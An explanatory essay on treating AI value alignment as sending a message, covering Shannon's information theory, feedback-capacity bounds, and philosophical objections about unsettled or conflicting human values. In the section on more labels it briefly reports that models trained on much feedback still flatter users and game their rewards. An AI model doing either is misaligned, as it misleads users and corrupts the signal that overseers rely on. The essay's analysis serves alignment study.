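# Limits of treating value alignment as a communication problem

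## What it means to model alignment as sending a message

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values of the people they serve. Nobody can write everything people care about in code, so developers have systems learn it from instructions, ratings of their answers and records of human behaviour. This process can be modelled as sending a message, with people conveying their values to a machine through a limited, error-prone signal. In this model, alignment succeeds if the machine works out from the signal what the people meant.

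Channel models of alignment describe it as the transmission of human values from a sender to a machine through a limited or noisy medium. Some are informal. *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1*, for instance, describes the central challenge as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search to acceptable solutions. Others are mathematical, such as *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), which treats agreement between a person and a far more capable AI in terms of how much communication it requires. Two objections to the channel model apply however good the channel is, and the theory that the model borrows from helps explain why.

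### Shannon's theory of communication

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied how to reproduce at one point a message selected at another. His communication system has five parts. An information source produces the message. A transmitter, or encoder, turns it into a signal. A channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, carries the signal, which noise may disturb on the way. A receiver, or decoder, ordinarily reverses what the transmitter did to reconstruct the message. The destination is the person or thing the message is for.

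Shannon set meaning aside on the first page, granting that messages frequently have meaning but calling such matters "irrelevant to the engineering problem". What matters to the engineer is that the sender picks the message from a set of possible messages. The equipment has to work for all of them, because nobody knows when designing it which one the sender will pick. Information in this sense measures how much the sender had to choose from. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which explains the theory for a wider audience, gives an example in which only two messages are possible, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". One on-or-off signal is enough to tell the addressee which of the two the sender chose.

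The measure is entropy. If X is the message and p(x) the probability of each possible message x, then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

gives the average uncertainty about X, in bits, before anything arrives. Sixteen equally likely messages make 4 bits and an evenly balanced yes or no makes 1. A source that can produce only one message has an entropy of zero and needs no channel at all. Shannon's example is a machine that computes the digits of π: a second machine at the far end could compute the same digits for itself.

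Now let Y be the received signal. Some uncertainty about X usually remains once Y is known, and the conditional entropy H(X|Y) measures it. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that the signal removed:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is zero when the signal has no connection with the message, and it equals H(X) when the signal settles the message completely. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information it can carry per use, whatever the mix of messages fed into it:

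C = max I(X;Y)

A small case shows the quantities at work. Someone answers a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and a fault on the line flips the answer one time in ten. A listener who hears "yes" should be 90% confident that the speaker said yes. The uncertainty left over is

H(X|Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the answer carried about 0.53 bits. That is also the capacity of this channel, as MacKay (2003) works out in a textbook on information theory.

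A 10% error rate loses nearly half the information because the listener doesn't know which answers the fault flipped. Shannon gave a milder example, a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. About 990 symbols a second arrive correctly, but the line conveys only 919 bits of information. If half the symbols are wrong, the listener learns nothing, because tossing a coin would also get half of them right.

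Errors caused by noise can be corrected, though. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, asking the question three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to about 3%. But repetition is inefficient. MacKay imagines disk drives that corrupt a tenth of their bits, and building one almost perfect drive by repetition takes about sixty of them. With clever enough coding and long enough blocks of data, two would be enough. Shannon had proved that some code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, but not above it.

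He also distinguished noise from distortion, in which the same input always produces the same altered output. If no two inputs produce the same output, the receiver can undo the distortion. A rater who always takes one point off long answers distorts the signal, while one who hits the wrong button when tired adds noise.

### From telegrams to values

The parts of the system carry over to alignment fairly naturally.

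| Part of the system | In a telegram | In alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person sending it | The person or people who hold the values |
| Message | The text | Their values |
| Encoder | The operator at the key | The act of judging and putting the judgment into words or ratings |
| Channel | The wire | The rating form or text box |
| Decoder | The operator at the far end | Training |
| Destination | The addressee | The trained system |

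The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater sees two answers from a language model and picks the better one. That choice carries at most one bit of information, and less if the rater sometimes makes mistakes. A training procedure uses many such choices to fit a second model, which predicts what raters would pick, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The raters send only their choices, so the training procedure has to infer whatever standard they were applying.

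Instructions can also serve as the signal. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* starts from the observation that speakers choose their words in order to communicate, so their choice of words is evidence. Someone who uses a loaded word when a neutral synonym was available reveals something about their attitude. A machine that interprets instructions this way would treat "I want X" as a clue to what the speaker is after, which may not be literally X.

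Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, writes the mapping in symbols to derive limits on what feedback can achieve. U stands for what people truly want. A person compresses U into an internal judgment H (not the H used for entropy) and expresses that judgment as feedback Y. The learner is the decoder, and it sees only Y and the publicly known context.

### Two assumptions that come with the model

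Borrowing the theory means taking on two assumptions. Both are harmless in telegraphy.

One assumption is that a definite message exists before transmission. The formulas above assign probabilities to the possible values of X, but in any single transmission the source has picked one, and the decoder gets it right or wrong. Cao's U plays the same role. A loss function scores each of the learner's actions against U, so U must have a value before anyone can call an action good or bad. The objection that people have no fixed message to send denies this assumption. On this view, people's values conflict, shift with context and are still forming, so on many questions X has no definite value. If that is correct, H(X|Y) is undefined for those questions rather than large, because there is no X for the receiver to be uncertain about.

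The other assumption is that success means recovering the message. This is reasonable for a telegraph company, whose job is over once the addressee has the text, but not for alignment, whose purpose is to get the machine to behave well. Weaver identified this gap in 1949, when he sorted the problems of communication into three levels: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively the received meaning changes conduct in the desired way. He conceded that Shannon's mathematics applies in the first instance only to the accuracy of the symbols.

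Weaver thought the theory also applied to meaning and conduct, partly because both can draw only on signals that get through. He was right that a bad enough line rules out reliably good conduct, but fixing the line isn't enough to produce it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) observes that the theory also doesn't determine whether the receiver has reconstructed the meaning the sender intended.

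Cao's model treats receiving the message and acting on it as a single step. The decoder takes in feedback and outputs an action, so the model has no separate way to represent a system that works out U correctly and then does something else. The other objection is about such a system. It holds that correctly receiving a message need not motivate a system to act on it.

Both objections would hold even if the channel were perfect, with H(X|Y) equal to zero, raters who never slip and instructions that always arrive intact. If people have no settled message on some question, there is nothing to send, and a machine that receives a message can still act on something else. More raters, repeated questions and better codes are good remedies for noise, but they don't address either problem. In practice, the first problem can be hard to tell apart from noise, since a person with no view and a person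 who slips can give similar answers.

### Belief, preference, value and motive

The objection about motives is easy to miss because the usual vocabulary treats several different things as the same. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, says he uses "objectives", "values" and "interests" as rough synonyms for ease of exposition. Plenty of other writing on alignment does the same without saying so. Four words are worth distinguishing, and an example set in a car showroom is enough to show how they differ.

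A car buyer has long been careful with money and hated debt. That is a value, a lasting standard by which she judges what is worth wanting or doing. Today she ranks a used hatchback above a new saloon. That is a preference, one person's ranking of some options at one time. Her preference could change by the afternoon without any change in the value. If the hatchback turned out to need a new gearbox, the same thrift might lead her to prefer the saloon.

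A car salesman has listened to a customer and has true beliefs about which car she prefers, an old hatchback, and why. But he earns a much larger commission on the saloon, and his desire for that commission is his motive, the state that moves him to choose one action over another. So he tells her, with great sympathy, that repairs on an old hatchback will use up her savings. He chose that argument because he knows what she cares about, so understanding her well helped him mislead her.

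Nothing went wrong in the communication from customer to salesman, and it wouldn't help her to explain herself again more slowly. Now put a colleague on the same floor who draws a fixed salary and likes to see people drive off in the right car. His beliefs about her are the same, down to the last detail, and he sells her the hatchback. The two men differ only in motive. (Philosophers have long argued over whether a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. The first salesman hasn't made one. He merely knows what somebody else wants.)

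LaCroix gives the opposite case in a footnote. One player picks a number, the other has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. The players' motives match perfectly, but the guesser can still fail for lack of information, which a single message would fix. The channel model describes this game exactly, but it leaves out differences in motive, which were the only problem in the showroom.

LaCroix would probably not accept that reading of the showroom. His everyday cases include a mechanic who may pad the bill and an estate agent who would take a lower price for a quicker sale, and he traces the trouble in all of them to unequal information. The car owner can't tell which repairs the car needs. In the economic model he draws on, if she had complete information, she could write a contract that made the mechanic act as she wished, whatever his motives. That may well be true, at least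 in the model. But the information she lacks would have to go from the mechanic to her, and a channel that carries human values to a machine runs in the opposite direction.

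## The case for the communication model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes alignment as a search for one design among an enormous number of possible AI systems, most of which would do things that people don't want. Each bit of information cuts the possibilities in half, so ten bits can narrow about a thousand candidates down to one, and twenty bits can do the same for about a million. Wentworth sees the central challenge as collecting enough bits about human values.

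The communication model is appealing partly because it assumes little about the AI. In his view, it hardly matters whether the system only answers questions or acts by itself, or whether there is one system or many, because somebody has to find an acceptable design in every case. The model also suggests why a reviewer's approval is weak protection, because in such a large space of possible designs, those that merely look good far outnumber those that are good.

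To work out how many bits alignment requires, Wentworth distinguishes people's values from whatever generates them. The values are complicated, but the human genome is small, and he estimates that the inborn part has no more than tens or hundreds of components, each about as complex as a rough face detector. The rest comes from experience, and a machine could in principle learn it from similar data. It isn't obvious which data, since Stone Age people had much the same genes as people today but probably rather different values. Wentworth also treats information about values and the ability to aim a system at them as one problem, which his critics dispute.

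### Unequal information

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, extends the economic analysis of mechanics and estate agents and concludes that robust value alignment is impossible without language. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose interests may differ. As with the mechanic, a fully informed principal could control the agent by contract, so the harm comes from private information. For example, a job applicant knows how skilled he is but the employer doesn't, and an insured driver takes risks that the insurer can't see. Sometimes both sides know the truth but neither can prove it to a court.

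Shared interests don't guarantee success either, as the number-guessing game shows. Conflicting values are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the problem, and LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of fixing unequal information. The more complicated the missing information, the richer the means of conveying it must be. Natural language is the richest means people have, because speakers can combine a limited stock of words into longer and longer phrases to be as specific as they like.

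The economic step depends on a condition that matters for machines: the agent must want something the contract offers, and a court must be able to enforce the contract. The mechanic, for example, usually wants money. With complete information, the principal knows which offer to make, but that knowledge can't make the agent care about the offer. LaCroix claims that language is necessary for alignment but says outright that it isn't sufficient.

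LaCroix's other argument is about learning from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what people do and infers the goals that would explain it. But many different goals would explain the same behaviour. A man who takes the stairs may want exercise, dislike lifts or have heard that the lift is broken. The method also assumes that people act optimally given their goals, which they don't. Asking him is faster and less ambiguous. It also allows for changes in his values. LaCroix points out that values shift over time, so training a system once on old data isn't enough. Critics of the communication model use the same fact against it, but LaCroix sees it as a reason to keep communicating.

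LaCroix doubts that language models can take part in such an exchange, because he thinks they learn the form of language without its meaning. But he allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough for some forms of misalignment. By that standard his doubt looks hard to sustain, since language models can already correct their work when someone tells them in ordinary prose what is wrong with it.

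### A limit on what feedback can convey

Neither argument says how many bits a person can actually supply. Cao derives a limit from the chain already described, which runs from a person's true wants to a judgment and then to feedback, with S for the publicly known context:

U → H → Y, given S

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system to summarise a forty-page lease. S is the lease and her request. U is what she wants from the summary, which may be specific because she has a dog and expects to move out early. She skims the summary and forms an impression, H, which overlooks some of what matters to her because she hasn't read the lease. Then she clicks a thumbs-up, Y, which conveys little of that impression.

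Each arrow has a capacity. Cognitive capacity is the most information that the judgment can carry about U, and articulation capacity is the most that the feedback can carry about the judgment. No later step can restore information lost in an earlier one (information theorists call this the data processing inequality), so the whole chain conveys at most the smaller of the two. Cao averages that smaller figure over contexts to get the total capacity, C. C differs slightly from Shannon's capacity because it depends on the mix of wants that people actually have, while Shannon's assumes the best possible mix of messages.

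Replacing the thumbs-up with a five-point scale would raise the feedback's maximum capacity from 1 bit to 2.3 bits. Giving the tenant a text box would greatly raise articulation capacity, but beyond some point her understanding of the lease would become the bottleneck. The rule implies that she would then need help understanding the lease, because further improvements to the form would make no difference.

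To turn capacity into a limit on performance, Cao imagines a list of M possible value profiles, each with an action that suits it. A loss between 0 and 1 scores every action. The action that suits a profile costs at most ε under that profile, and an action that suits any other costs at least ε + Δ. Chance picks one of the M profiles, all equally likely, the person gives feedback and the learner acts. A learner that nearly always acts well has in effect worked out which profile it faces, and a theorem called Fano's inequality limits how often anyone can do that:

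P(wrong profile) ≥ 1 − (I(U;Y|S) + log 2) / log M

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the intuition. Errors can be rare only if the signal removes nearly all of the initial uncertainty, log M. Each wrong identification costs at least ε + Δ, and the feedback conveys at most C. Together these give a bound on the average loss, or risk:

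risk ≥ (ε + Δ)(1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero and rules nothing out.

Take about a million profiles, or exactly 2²⁰, so that identifying one takes 20 bits. Let ε = 0 and Δ = 1, which means that the right action costs nothing and any other is a complete failure. Suppose the feedback conveys 9 bits. Measured in bits, log 2 is 1, and so

risk ≥ 1 − (9 + 1) / 20 = 0.5

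The learner fails at least half the time, however good the training procedure. (The paper uses natural logarithms. Anyone who puts 9 bits into its formula without converting them will get a floor of about 0.3, which is wrong.)

Most channels would do worse than that. If the 9 bits come from a questionnaire with 512 possible responses, each response leaves 2,048 profiles on average, and the learner's best guess fails 99.95% of the time. Fano's inequality must hold for every channel that conveys 9 bits, including one that delivers the whole message 45% of the time and nothing otherwise. That channel fails about 55% of the time, so no bound based on mutual information alone could be much higher than a half.

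The figure also depends heavily on what counts as failure. Suppose U is a ranking of ten options and the loss is the share of the 45 pairs that the learner puts in the wrong order, a case for which Cao gives the constants. There are about 3.6 million rankings, or 21.8 bits, so identifying the right one is slightly harder than before. But the nearest wrong ranking has only one pair out of order, so Δ is 1/45 and the floor drops from 50% to 1.2%. Using a list of rankings that lie further apart might raise the floor again. Even so, the floor in the first example is high in large part because that example counts every near miss as a complete failure.

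The formula can also be rearranged to give the capacity needed to reach a target risk. Reducing the risk in the first example to 10% would take at least 17 bits of feedback, or at least 35 if the number of profiles were squared. Cao infers that a system meant to serve people with many different values needs a correspondingly better channel.

### When more labels would help

The bound does not depend on the number of labels, meaning individual pieces of feedback. Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot by itself lower the risk, and suggests that this may help explain why models trained on a lot of feedback still flatter users and game their rewards. Once training has extracted what the feedback conveys about U, further optimisation can only fit quirks of the channel, such as raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

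That conclusion depends on how Cao sets up the samples. They are independent, and each has its own U, so each label reflects a separate target. The learner then has to act on a new U after seeing a single new Y. From a million earlier labels it can learn how people in general turn their wants into ratings, but not which of the M profiles it faces this time. The bound also assumes that the context carries no information about the profile. A system that could already guess a lot about a person from context would have fewer plausible profiles to choose between.

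The nearest everyday case is an assistant that has served a million customers and gets one short instruction from the next. But people who hope that AI will learn human values usually have in mind a fairly stable U that the system can ask about many times. Scarlett and Cevher show that if the answers are independent given U, the information they convey together is at most the sum of what each conveys, so the ceiling rises from C to nC for n answers. In the million-profile example, a second answer can lower the floor from 0.5 to 0.05, and a third removes it.

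Removing the floor doesn't guarantee success, because nC is only an upper bound. Repeating a question averages out noise, but if two profiles always produce the same answers to it, the learner has to ask a different question to tell them apart.

Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, analyses a case of this kind, in which a language model supplies the labels. For example, an instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe might not mention sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. The model's interpretation doesn't depend on which reading the instruction's author intended, so its labels carry no information about the author's intent. Anahtarci proves that the learner's worst-case error is then at least half the share of inputs for which the model gives appreciable probability to more than one label. If a tenth of comments are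 ambiguous to the model in this way, the worst-case error is at least 5%, however many labels the learner sees.

Unlike the targets in the earlier bound, this target stays fixed, and asking the author about sarcasm would remove the floor. The floor also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Anahtarci audited a small open model, one prompt produced a measurable floor but a paraphrase did not.

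More labels don't help if each one concerns a different target, or if the channel doesn't transmit the difference that matters. Cao's bound gives no reason to think more labels would be useless when one person with settled values answers varied questions.

### Agents that draw different distinctions

A list of M profiles works only if sender and receiver share it. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* drops that assumption. Its agents have limited memory, so each groups together situations it can't tell apart. In one small simulated world, an agent with more memory distinguishes 781 classes of past events and an agent with less distinguishes 289. Situations that the first agent would handle differently can fall into a single class for the second. To preserve the first agent's intent, messages have to identify the situation, which in this world takes about 1.4 bits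 per step if all the classes are equally common. Below the critical rate, some of the intent is lost whatever code the agents use. Two agents of equal capacity need no messages for this purpose.

The same reasoning suggests that a large gap in ability between people and AI would greatly increase the communication needed for agreement, and each comparison between two answers conveys little. Nobody can yet calculate how much communication a real system would need, because nobody knows how to count the distinctions that a person or a language model draws. Many of those distinctions may have no bearing on anything people value, which would make the true amount lower. The bits counted in the theorem also go from the AI to the human, to keep the person informed of what the AI intends, whereas human ratings go from the human to the AI.

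### What richer signals are worth

If feedback is a narrow channel, widening it should help more than sending more through it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter language model in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Usually, the model attempts a problem and receives only one bit of feedback, which is whether it succeeded. In their setup, a much larger model also wrote a critique of each attempt.

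One of the tests was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Before training, the small model solved 5.8% of these puzzles. Training on right-or-wrong rewards raised that to 37.3%, and two methods of learning from the critiques raised it to 80.2% and 88.0%. The first method did markedly worse when the researchers replaced the critiques with a bare statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the gains were small, from 52.6% to at most 56.7%.

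Giving the model critiques wasn't always enough, because the training procedure also had to make it learn from them. In another arrangement, Song and colleagues let the model read the critiques and revise its answer, but trained it only on the resulting rewards. It then solved 35.2% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles on its first attempt without help, slightly fewer than when it was trained on rewards without seeing critiques.

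These results support the communication model in the setting that suits it best. It explains why a thumbs-up teaches so little, and it gives developers a reason to find out which stage is the bottleneck before they pay for more ratings. But puzzles have correct answers, and the critic was a far larger model that could point out mistakes. How far the results apply to feedback about values depends on whether the people giving it have something equally definite to convey.

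### Where U comes from

A puzzle has a solution before anyone writes a critique. The counterpart to that solution in Cao's model is U, defined as the latent task target and glossed as "what humans truly want". Beyond this definition, the paper gives no argument that U exists, and its proofs hold whatever U is. The cognitive science it cites supports the arrow from U to H, since people simplify tasks and judge with limited mental resources, but doesn't establish that a complete U existed before people simplified it.

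Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, also assumes that a true classification of harm exists. Young argues that no specification can fully capture harm, because the information a specification carries about the true classification is always less than that classification's entropy. The proof is only a sketch, and its main step is that the truth lies outside the specification and so must contain something the specification lacks. That doesn't follow, since a photocopy is separate from the original and can still carry every word of it. Young also proposes to estimate the entropy of harm from how much people disagree when they label it. In the formal model, however, a single function sorts every state into harmful or not harmful, and disagreement between labellers is evidence about that function only if it exists.

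Cao's model is more flexible than this because U can differ between contexts, which gives defenders an answer to the objection that values shift. But within each context the formulas require U to be specified, even for a person who has no view on the question. Adding a profile for "doesn't mind" wouldn't help, since not minding is also a definite view.

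## The objection that people have no fixed message to send

Most research on alignment doesn't say what U is. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 alignment papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Developers can easily collect preferences by asking people to choose between options, but those choices don't show that people have definite values behind them.

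The objection that people have no fixed message to send combines four claims. People's preferences can contradict one another. What they value varies with their role and situation. Some of their values are still forming when a machine has to act. And what they say and do may be compatible with almost any values. Each claim is a problem for a different part of the channel model, and the last doesn't imply that the message is missing.

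### Preferences that run in a circle

A woman is looking for a flat and compares three of them, two at a time.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 30 minutes |
| B | £950 | 40 minutes |
| C | £900 | 50 minutes |

She doesn't think £50 a month is worth worrying about, so when two rents are that close she takes the flat with the shorter commute. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C. But a difference of £100 matters to her, so she prefers C, the cheaper flat, to A.

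No ranking can reproduce those three choices, because whichever flat it puts first, she turned that flat down for another. She chose C over A, A over B, and B over C. Ties don't help, because she isn't indifferent between any two of the flats. Of the six rankings without ties, three get one choice wrong and three get two wrong.

This would happen even over a perfect channel, where all three bits of her answers arrive intact. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, six of which are rankings and two of which are circles. When the answers form a circle, a decoder that allows only for rankings has to output a message she didn't send.

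The standard way of learning from choices makes this mistake in a revealing form. It assumes that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually pick the option with the higher score but sometimes slip. For two options the assumption is

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = β(U(A) − U(B))

where U scores each option and β measures how reliably the person picks the higher score. Write out the same expression for B against C and for C against A, add the three together, and the scores cancel. The total is always zero, so the model can't make all three of her choices likelier than not. If she gives the same three answers a hundred times over, the best fit scores the flats equally and puts every answer at fifty-fifty. She is perfectly predictable, and the model treats her as if she were tossing a coin.

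Groups can have circular preferences even when every member has a clear ranking. Suppose one rater ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, when it pools the choices of many raters, is equivalent to an election rule called the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. In this example, all three options would tie. The Borda count always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but another election rule might produce a different one from the same votes. LaCroix had traced misalignment mainly to unequal information, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the variety of people a system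 serves as a separate source.

The woman does have a message to send. Her rule about rents and commutes is definite, and a decoder that allowed for rules as well as rankings could learn it and predict every choice she makes between two flats. The rule fails only when all three flats are on the market and an assistant has to book one. If the assistant compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, it books C. If it starts with B and C, it books A, and if it starts with A and C, it books B. Her rule doesn't favour any of these orders, so she has no answer to send about which flat to book until she thinks again.

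### Values that vary with role and situation

*Beyond Preferences*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues against a cluster of views they call preferentism. Its main tenets are that preferences adequately represent human values, that acting rationally means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore satisfy human preferences. They think people instead construct preferences as needed from their values and reasons, and that a record of preferences leaves out why people had them.

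They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. Someone choosing a restaurant, for example, first judges each place separately on food, noise, price and speed. She then weighs those judgments against one another, as far as she can, in a way that suits the occasion, and finally books a table. If she is taking a toddler to lunch, speed matters a lot and noise hardly matters, but on a first date she cares much more about noise than speed. Her tastes may be the same on both days, but a system that had learned only from her dates would pick a bad place for lunch with the toddler.

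The ratings that developers use for training also capture only a narrow judgment. A rater who picks the answer that follows the instructions better has judged how well each answer responds to those instructions. Her choice doesn't show which answer she would want for herself, or which would be better all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If asked whether such a model would be a good thing, legal and moral considerations included, some of the same people might well say no, and neither answer would be a mistake.

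*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) offers some evidence that a bare preference reveals little about the standard behind it. The study used PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models, and examined the conversations meant to be about values or controversial subjects. A language model sorted the reasons people gave for preferring one response to another. Only 11.4% of the written feedback explicitly attributed the preference to agreement on values. General quality, such as fluency or helpfulness, mattered more. People don't always write down their reasons, so the true share is probably higher, but the preference label alone wouldn't show it.

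The same value can require different things of people in different professional roles. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which builds on work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, maps how abstract values translate into conduct in different professions. For example, an auditor and a defence lawyer can care equally about honesty, but the auditor may have to report a client's false accounts, while the lawyer usually has to keep them confidential.

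All this breaks the assumption that one message will work everywhere. The repair is easy in principle, because Cao's U can already differ between contexts. The sender would list the contexts and a set of wants for each. A thousand unrelated sets of 20 bits each would make a message of 20,000 bits, though it could be much shorter if a few values explained most of the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach for systems with a narrow job. People buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result.

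They doubt that it will work for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life, since that would amount to solving many narrow problems and combining the answers, which can conflict. For example, a woman may have a work deadline on the evening of her son's school play. As an employee she would stay at work, and as a mother she would go to the play, but an assistant that manages her diary has to enter something for that evening. The list correctly includes both entries, but it doesn't include a way to choose between them unless she has one.

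Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. The assistant would use what it learns about a person's preferences to serve those standards. In a hard choice, for example, it would inform the person and leave the decision to her. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, agrees that matching preferences is the wrong goal but disagrees about why. It argues that preferences can be coherent and locally legitimate and still drive societal dysfunction, and that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. If so, some of the worst preferences are clear enough to communicate.

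### Options that no ranking puts in order

Sometimes people have no fixed message to send because the options themselves are hard to compare. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are incommensurable, or have no common measure. It concludes that no consistent utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, can completely represent human values.

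That goes too far. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out in *Hard Choices* (2017) that things without a common unit can still be ranked. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to someone's well-being, yet the achievement clearly contributes more. If a person could put all her options in order, a machine could number them in that order, and the numbers would be a utility function that records only the ranking. The objection therefore needs some other reason why people can't rank all their options.

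Chang finds it in cases like this one. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, then adding enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely tastier would make it better than the sorbet. But you may still find that neither the improved pie nor the sorbet is better. In that case the plain pie was neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equal to it, and no pair of numbers can represent that.

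Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the result, because you have tasted both desserts and nobody is better placed to judge. Chang says the two are "on a par". They are comparable and similarly tasty, but they differ too much in kind for one to be tastier or for both to be equally tasty. She thinks many of life's hard choices have this structure, such as whether to become a philosopher or a lawyer. A small rise in the lawyer's salary would make law a better career than it was without making it better than philosophy.

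A machine could receive a message like this if the format allowed it. One way is to use several utility functions and accept only the rankings they share. For example, one function might score the sorbet at 8, the pie with cream at 6 and the plain pie at 5, while another scores them at 4, 8 and 7. Both rank the pie with cream above the plain pie, so the machine does too. They disagree about whether the sorbet is better or worse than the pies, so the machine leaves its place open rather than treating it as tied with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several formats that can leave such gaps, and cite experiments in which people's preferences had them.

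Parity causes more trouble when somebody has to act. If two options are equally good, a coin toss will do. Chang thinks that it won't do for options on a par, at least as far as the merits of the options go. What a person can do is commit herself. By putting herself behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she gives herself a reason to choose it that she didn't have before, and it may then become true that she has most reason to be a philosopher. (She can also drift into law because it will please her parents. Chang remarks that law schools are full of drifters.)

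On this account, a decoder can't find a person's answer in advance because the person's commitment is what makes it the answer. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports a 2025 lecture in which Chang considered the reply that a machine might predict the commitment. Chang answered that the machine's values and the human's will diverge unless the human actually commits. She therefore proposes, in *Human in the Loop!*, that machines should recognise hard choices and put them to a person, and she leads a team at Oxford that is developing software to do this.

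Not everyone agrees that parity rules out deciding by coin toss. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) denies that picking arbitrarily is wrong in every hard choice. Other philosophers think that hard choices involve some indeterminacy, and Chang says that, if they did, it would always be rational to settle them however one likes. She rejects the idea because it would make the hardness of the choice disappear, but that would matter little for a trivial choice such as dessert. If arbitrary picking is acceptable, an assistant can act well without a further message, and the gap in the ranking does no harm. The channel model has a problem only with choices where it matters that the person makes them.

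### Values that are still forming

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter from a book on what she calls aspiration, Callard (2018) asks where a new value comes from. Her example is a student who takes a class on classical music because she has a faint sense that she is missing something. The student pinches herself to stay awake through symphonies and works for her teacher's approval. Years later she buys season tickets and is upset when she has to miss a concert.

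Callard sets up the problem as a dilemma, adapted from Galen Strawson. If the love of music followed from values the student already had, she only worked out their consequences and didn't acquire a new value. If it had no rational connection with those values, it merely happened to her. Neither seems right, because the value was new and she worked to acquire it. Callard reverses the usual direction of authority, so that the student's early efforts make sense, and succeed or fail, by the standard of the person she is trying to become. Once she gets there, she may say, "This was what I was after all along," though she couldn't have said at the start what "this" was.

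Suppose that a machine had extracted every fact about the student's values on the first day of class. It would have found an inkling, some determination and a wish to please her teacher, but not the love of music, because she didn't have it yet. A very good machine might have predicted that love. Callard can accept this, since she allows that the student's earlier desires can cause the later ones in the ordinary way. But a prediction of what someone will value isn't a report of what she values now. The same problem applies to Wentworth's hope that a small inborn generator plus experience will account for human values, because part of the experience is still to come and could turn out in several ways.

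The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what people care about. Having a child can do both. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says this doesn't rule out deciding rationally to have one. But she thinks people can't do so by imagining what having their own child will be like, assigning values to the outcomes they imagine and choosing accordingly. Someone who has never had a child can't supply those values, and a decoder would need them.

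In a review of Paul's *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) explains that Paul thinks a person can still choose rationally if she values discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out well or badly. He calls this surprising, since one would have thought that people could rationally decline to become vampires without valuing that discovery. It can also be unclear whose message counts. A woman who dreads motherhood may become a mother who wouldn't undo it for anything. Both could express themselves with complete clarity, and the machine would still have no rule for choosing between their messages.

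A cautious system that watched only for big decisions could miss gradual changes in what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that love can change people little by little. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor dinner afterward transforms anyone, and it becomes clear only decades later how far the couple's preferences and plans have moved.

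Both accounts have critics. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, sees no special puzzle in the music student. He once hated running and trained himself to love it. At first he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. Later the running got easier, and in time he noticed pleasures he hadn't known about, such as control over his fatigue. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and the reasons changed. He adds that aspirants usually know something about their goal, if only because they can point to people who have reached it. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, likewise argues that experiences of the kind Paul describes pose no problem for standard theories of rational choice.

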